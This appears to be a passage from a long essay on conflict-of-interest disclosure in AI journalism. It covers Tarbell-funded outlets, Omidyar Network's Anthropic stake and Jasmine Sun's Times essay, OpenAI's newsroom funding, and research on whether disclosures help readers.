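The staff biographies on the About page of Transformer, Tarbell's publication, list editor Shakeel Hashim's former job as head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism and his current place on Tarbell's leadership team. Listing the former job discloses a link to the movement more clearly than anything in Lovely's biographies.

That second role complicates the editorial independence from Tarbell that Transformer promises on its ethics page, because the person who leads the newsroom also helps to lead Tarbell. A reader would have to compare the two pages to notice this.

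Standing disclosures can also be hard to date. Transformer lists 8 September 2025 as the date its ethics page was last updated, but the page uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the philanthropy adopted two months later, so someone evidently revised the page without changing the date. The change was harmless, but a reader checking an older article might need to know which ties the page listed when the article was published.

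In *Jensen Huang should resign*, published on 9 November 2026, Hashim (2026) called on Nvidia's chief executive to step down. Hashim wrote that Huang had just admitted to an affair, widely thought to be with a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, and that he appeared to have misled investors by describing their dealings as "completely normal". The editorial also raised Nvidia's opposition to chip export controls.

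Hashim's case was partly about disclosure. If Huang had not told Nvidia's board about the affair, or had not withdrawn from decisions about Megaspeed, Hashim thought that alone would require him to resign. Transformer has a comparable rule for its reporters, who can't directly cover a company where their spouse works.

The editorial has no note about Transformer's funders. Transformer's rules didn't require one, because no funder appears in the article. A note would have added little to the argument about Huang's conduct, since Hashim linked to the statements and to Nvidia's code of conduct. It would have been more useful for the passage on export controls, because Transformer's main funder takes a close interest in AI policy.

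Fried, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Jensen out* on 12 November that Huang had resigned. The resignation doesn't show that the editorial had any influence, but it does suggest that the demand wasn't so eccentric that only a funder's agenda could explain it.

### Notes in the article, and the "Machine Gods" grant

Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox inspired by effective altruism, has put disclosures in the articles themselves. In 2025 it disclosed in its AI coverage that its parent company, Vox Media, had a partnership agreement with OpenAI. It also disclosed in some articles about Anthropic that the foundation of James McClave, an early Anthropic investor, helped fund Future Perfect.

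The note about McClave discloses an indirect tie in a single sentence that readers don't have to search for. It omits how much the foundation gave and the section's roots in effective altruism. But it shows that an outlet can explain a link between a funder and an AI company briefly enough to fit in an ordinary article.

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, has told readers in his columns on AI that his partner works at Anthropic, and has linked to an ethics statement with more detail. He has continued to write about Anthropic. Transformer would probably not allow a reporter in his position to cover the company directly, even with a disclosure.

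In October 2026 Newton and Kevin Roose, the former hosts of the podcast Hard Fork, launched a twice-weekly show with NPR called "Machine Gods". Tarbell gave the show $480,000, nearly twice the $250,000 it gave to NPR's Power and Influence team. By Abu-Fadel's figures, Tarbell had committed about $400,000 over the previous four years, mostly to early-career journalists and individual reporting projects. That total can't include all of the pay for Tarbell's fellows, but the podcast's grant is still far larger than any earlier grant to reporters.

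Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, the hosts of *Machine Gods*, describe their approach as "AI realism". According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they placed themselves between sceptics who doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence and people who want to develop AI as fast as possible. They thought both positions reflected self-interest. They also promised to take warnings from AI company employees seriously, but said they had "always resisted being doomer journalists".

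Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell through Platformer and that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions. This is some evidence that the firewall works, but Roose was describing a colleague's experience, and Tarbell was about to fund their new show.

Newton now has two ties that bear on many of the same stories. His partner's job gives him a personal interest in Anthropic, and the grant connects both hosts to Tarbell, a nonprofit that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. For the second episode, they interviewed two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Both ties were relevant because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Tarbell's donors care about how AI companies handle safety. A listener who heard only about Newton's partner might watch for favouritism towards Anthropic without considering who was funding the show.

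## How far disclosure should reach, and what the evidence shows

### Jasmine Sun's essay on Anthropic

In November 2026 the New York Times opinion section hired Jasmine Sun. Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times announces new hires in Opinion* called her "a leading voice on AI". The day after announcing the hire, the Times ran her essay about a year of conversations with Anthropic's employees. It covered their views on AI safety and whether the company could keep to its safety mission after selling shares to the public. Anthropic set the price of those shares the same day.

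ZeroHedge, a financial blog, then reported that Sun had received $50,000 from Omidyar Network, an Anthropic shareholder, and that the essay didn't mention the payment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) summarised the report on 29 November in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职*. A day later, Strom (2026) called the money "Anthropic funding" in *NYTimes*, a post on the conservative site HotAir. That was wrong, because Omidyar, not Anthropic, paid for the residency.

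Omidyar's own documents confirm most of the original charge. In January, Omidyar Network (2026) named Sun as one of nine Reporters in Residence for the next six months. Her subject was to be the "communities, values, and subcultures that drive the AI industry". The job advertisement, Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered $8,000 a month and $2,000 for travel, a total of $50,000 over the six months. The advertisement gives the standard terms and doesn't record what Sun received, but there is little reason to doubt the figure.

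Omidyar Network (2024) also announced its purchase of Anthropic shares in FTX's bankruptcy sale. It bought just under 50,000 shares, for $1.5 million according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. ZeroHedge valued the stake at more than $55 million when trading opened. At the offer price of $83, 50,000 shares would be worth only about $4 million, so ZeroHedge's figure makes sense only if Anthropic had since split each share into ten or so. Such a split is plausible, but Omidyar's announcement can't confirm it.

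The claim that the essay had no disclosure comes from ZeroHedge. According to 凤凰网, ZeroHedge's report included no reply from the Times. 凤凰网's summary doesn't mention a reply from Sun either. Cillian Crosson replied for the Tarbell Center, which had also supported Sun. He said Tarbell hadn't funded the Times essay. It had funded an article by Sun in August about data centres, and that article disclosed the grant.

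Sun acknowledges the residency on her newsletter's About page, where she thanks Omidyar's programme by name and writes that she works "without any external editorial oversight". The page probably predates the Times job, since it calls her a contributor at The Atlantic. It doesn't mention Omidyar's Anthropic shares, so even a reader who found the page would have had to look further to see the connection.

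Nobody has produced direct evidence that Omidyar influenced the essay. Omidyar's terms gave it no editorial discretion, and Sun's stipend didn't depend on Anthropic's share price. The residency had ended about four months before the essay appeared.

The tie was still closer than those four months suggest. If Sun's year of conversations ran up to publication, Omidyar was paying her for about half of it. Residents also checked in with Omidyar's staff about twice a month. Omidyar had a particular interest in Sun's question, which was whether Anthropic's safety priorities would survive the share offering. Its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, told ImpactAlpha that he had offered Anthropic an investor who was "there for the returns, but also for the impact considerations". Omidyar hoped that investors like itself would help protect those priorities.

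Two earlier cases suggest that asking for a disclosure would not have been unusual. In February 2026 The Guardian launched "Reworked", a series on AI and work, in partnership with Omidyar. The newspaper didn't disclose Omidyar's Anthropic shares at first but later added a note about them, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026). The note didn't give the size of the investment.

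The other case concerned the Times itself, which had promised that its columnist Nicholas Kristof would disclose when someone he reported on had donated to his campaign for governor of Oregon. Tani (2026) found in *New York Times’ Kristof quoted former campaign donors in columns* that he had quoted some of these donors. The campaign ended in 2022, so the Times had already accepted that a tie can matter to readers years after the donations stop.

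### Three rules applied to three articles

A newsroom could require a writer to disclose only whoever is paying them now, or anyone who has paid them in the past year. It could also require them to disclose any stake those payers hold in the article's subject. The table applies these rules to Sun's essay, the NBC News story on OpenAI's subpoenas, and an article by Garrison Lovely about a lawsuit that threatened Anthropic.

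Omidyar Network announced that Lovely's residency would start in January 2025 and last six months, and it had advertised that round as ending in June. He published the article on 25 July, a few weeks after the residency was due to end.

| Article | Current direct payer only | Any payer in the past year | Past year's payers and their holdings in the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun on Anthropic's employees, November 2026 | Nothing beyond the Times | Omidyar and Tarbell | Omidyar, its Anthropic shares, and Tarbell |
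| NBC fellow on OpenAI's subpoenas, October 2025 | Tarbell | Tarbell | Tarbell, with no known holdings to add |
| Lovely on Anthropic's legal exposure, July 2025 | Not Omidyar; possibly his newsletter's donor | Omidyar, and possibly the newsletter's donor | Omidyar and its Anthropic shares, and possibly the newsletter's donor |

The narrowest rule depends too much on timing. Lovely would have had to disclose the residency in June but not in July, although his relationship with Omidyar probably changed little in between. A one-year limit is also arbitrary, but it at least covers the period when a writer probably did much of the reporting.

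Naming the payer isn't enough in the two Anthropic cases, because few readers will know that Omidyar owns shares in the company. One sentence could have told them: "The author held a residency until July at Omidyar Network, which owns shares in Anthropic." ImpactAlpha made a similar disclosure in its article on the share purchase, stating in a short parenthesis that Omidyar and the Ford Foundation had sponsored some of its projects and that Ford was an investor in ImpactAlpha.

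Even the widest of the three rules would not have covered the tie that OpenAI complained about at NBC, because the Future of Life Institute was one of Tarbell's donors, not one of its holdings. A rule meant to cover both disputes would have to apply when the payer has a stake in anyone in the story, and also when anyone in the story has funded the payer.

Tracing ties another step back adds more names to a disclosure. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supplies most of Tarbell's income, was an early investor in Anthropic, so Sun's note could have mentioned that too. The Times has licensed its articles to Amazon since 2025, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. If such indirect ties always needed a note, the Times would have to add one to almost everything it published about Anthropic. Eventually the list would be so long that readers would stop reading it, and the ties most likely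 to matter would be harder to find.

Lovely's article also shows the risk of guessing a story's slant from its funding. *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* (Lovely, 2025) explained how a class action over pirated books could cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and such publicity was bad for a shareholder. Lovely's *Original reporting* page also lists an exclusive accusing Anthropic of backing away from its safety commitments, published in May 2025, during the residency itself.

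Two articles show that Omidyar's money didn't stop Lovely from criticising Anthropic, which Omidyar partly owned. They can't rule out influence on other work, and a funder that wants Anthropic to be safer might welcome criticism of its safety record. Lovely could still have told readers of the lawsuit article about the shares. He warned them twice that Anthropic's lawyers had an incentive to exaggerate the stakes, but didn't mention Omidyar.

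### Is effective altruism a conflict of interest or a viewpoint?

Sun also writes on her About page that she doesn't belong to any "camp", including effective altruism. Few writers address the question so directly, and it isn't clear that they should have to.

The case for treating EA as a viewpoint is that newspapers don't disclose their reporters' other beliefs. They don't print a reporter's religion beside an article about abortion, or say how their political correspondents voted. Nobody is paid for believing that AI is dangerous, and every writer on the subject has some opinion about how dangerous it is. Labeling only effective altruists would suggest that everyone else is neutral, including writers who dismissed the risk as science fiction years ago.

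A label could also mislead. Tani describes EA as a "loose movement", and someone who joined it to donate to malaria charities may have no strong view on AI. Readers who dislike the movement might use the label as a reason to ignore an article's evidence.

The case for treating EA as a conflict of interest is that the movement offers its members more than a set of beliefs. It has donors, employers, conferences and friendships, and many of these overlap with the AI safety field. A writer who publicly decided that AI risk was exaggerated could lose grants, job prospects and friends, whereas a voter who changes party in private risks none of these. The movement is also in the news itself, as when FTX collapsed and when OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman. Members who write about such events have some stake in how they affect the movement.

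The comparison with political parties only partly supports keeping EA ties private. Newsrooms usually leave a reporter's vote private, but many restrict what the reporter can do for a party. The New York Times, for instance, doesn't let its journalists give money to candidates or campaign for them. The equivalent for EA would be to let writers keep their beliefs private but ask about their jobs, grants, donations and organising.

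That distinction deals with most cases. A reporter who has read some of the movement's books and agrees with them has nothing to disclose in an article about chip exports, but one who used to work for an EA organisation probably has a tie to disclose. Whether writers should disclose the pledge to give away a tenth of their income would depend on where the money goes. Those who give it to AI safety groups rather than malaria charities are funding organisations they may have to cover.

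If an article is about effective altruism itself, the writer's membership in the movement is relevant even if it brings no money or job, just as party membership would be in an article defending the party. Lovely's 2023 essay on EA and OpenAI's board is an example.

### Money from AI companies

AI companies support newsrooms on a similar scale to the philanthropies concerned about those companies. Richard Tofel, a former president of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, put OpenAI's cash support for American newsrooms at $25 million in his October 2026 essay *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*. That roughly equals Tarbell's recorded income from all donors since 2022, and is two and a half times the size of the new Tarbell fund that Tani reported that month.

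Some of the money pays for newsroom staff. In October 2024 the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news, launched a programme to which OpenAI and Microsoft each promised $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for their own AI services. According to Nieman Lab, the cash was to hire a two-year AI fellow at each participating newsroom. The first five recipients included The Seattle Times, Newsday and The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI had already announced a $5 million partnership with the American Journalism Project, which passed money on to 13 nonprofit newsrooms.

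Other support comes as free products or training. OpenAI (2026) announced more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions for two journalism schools and offered its tools to all 50 or more news organisations that the American Journalism Project supports. In 2023 it gave New York University a grant to help launch a journalism ethics initiative whose subjects include AI. The announcement names these partners but gives no dollar total, and it includes no request that recipients tell readers about the support when they cover OpenAI. Tarbell, by contrast, asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support.

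Licensing deals are a separate source of money, in which an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles to train models or answer users' questions. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Hearst covered more than 40 local newspapers, including the Houston Chronicle and the San Francisco Chronicle. Publishers can fairly say that such a deal is a sale, much like an advertisement, rather than a gift. But a publisher that hopes to renew a large contract has a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer.

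Money from AI companies and money from AI safety funders probably create different risks. A Lenfest fellow is an engineer who might build a search tool for the newspaper's archive or help its advertising staff, so OpenAI isn't helping to choose who reports on it. Tarbell chooses reporters who will cover AI, so its choice of people could affect coverage more. But OpenAI is often in the news and faces lawsuits and regulators, and newsrooms that build their products around its tools may find it hard to stop using them. That dependence affects the whole newsroom, while a Tarbell fellowship supports a single reporter.

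Critics of safety funding have generally not applied their disclosure rule to company money. The Daily Caller News Foundation criticised The Guardian over Omidyar's stake in Anthropic without mentioning that The Guardian has had a licensing partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, since February 2025. That partnership pays the newspaper's owner directly, so it is a closer tie than a funder's shares in Anthropic.

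OpenAI's complaint to NBC, which concerned an indirect tie to a small donor, has the same weakness. By that standard, The Philadelphia Inquirer should mention its OpenAI-funded fellowship whenever it reports on OpenAI or on groups that campaign against the company. One such group is ControlAI, whose sponsored SciShow video the Inquirer has covered.

News organisations can be inconsistent too. Semafor broke the story of NBC's late note, but in November 2026 it had to add disclosures of paid relationships with political consultants to 11 of its own articles and newsletters, according to Editor and Publisher's *Semafor adds disclosures about payments to political consultants*.

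Disclosing company ties is practical, since some outlets already do it. The Times regularly notes in its AI articles that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. Vox's Future Perfect has disclosed its parent company's deal with OpenAI and a donor's investment in Anthropic, which is close to what an even-handed rule would require.

### Does disclosure help readers?

The best-known experiment on disclosed conflicts gives some reason for doubt. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, gave them advice.

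In one group, the advisers earned more if the guesses were accurate. In the other two, they earned more if the guesses were high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The researchers told the guessers about this incentive in only one of those two.

Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average. Those with a secret conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The average guesses in the three groups were about $14, $17 and $18. Disclosure reduced the guessers' earnings and increased the advisers'.

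Cain and colleagues suggested that the advisers may have exaggerated more because they felt freer to do so once the guessers had been warned, and because they expected the guessers to discount their advice.

Unlike these advisers, journalists are rarely paid according to what their readers end up believing. Editors also check their work, and readers can compare it with other reporting. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a funding note would make a reporter more biased. Its finding about the guessers applies more directly. Readers can learn from a note about Omidyar's shares that they should be careful, but not how much to discount what they read, so they could easily discount too little or too much.

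Disclosure may also work by changing what people accept. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that having to disclose a conflict of interest made advisers more likely to turn it down when they could. A freelancer who would be embarrassed to print a funder's name might likewise refuse the money, but a newsroom that can't otherwise afford an AI reporter has less freedom to refuse.

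Readers have to notice a disclosure for it to help them. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans studied native advertising, which is paid content designed to look like an ordinary article. In their first experiment, fewer than one in ten participants recognised it as advertising. In the second, which tracked eye movements, about 90% noticed a label in the middle of the article, 60% noticed one at the bottom and 40% noticed one at the top. Funding notes differ from advertising labels, but the result suggests that many readers will miss a line at the end of an article, and that even more will miss a biography on another page.

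There is much less research on notes about philanthropic funding. No published experiment appears to have tested how a note like NBC's affects readers of a story about AI. Such a note might make readers more careful or make them trust the reporter more for being open. It could also lead them to dismiss accurate reporting, as Tarbell's defenders fear.

### What foundation money does to coverage

Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed 74 people involved in nonprofit international news, including journalists and funders, to study how foundation money affects journalists (*Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism*, 2019). The foundations generally didn't try to dictate content, but their money encouraged longer articles on particular themes, often outside the main news agenda. It also gave journalists extra work, such as showing funders the impact of their stories.

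This fits both the firewall defence and the critics' worry about selection effects. Omidyar's advertisement for Sun's residency, for example, ruled out any editorial discretion for Omidyar but gave priority to reporters whose beats overlapped with Omidyar's interests, such as competition, worker power and the governance of technology.

Interviews can't show how large the effect is, because they don't show what the same newsrooms would have published without the money. Nobody seems to have published a systematic content analysis of Tarbell-funded stories. The closest substitutes are the Washington Examiner's review of fellows' topics and Tani's impressions, and neither includes a comparison between fellows and other reporters.
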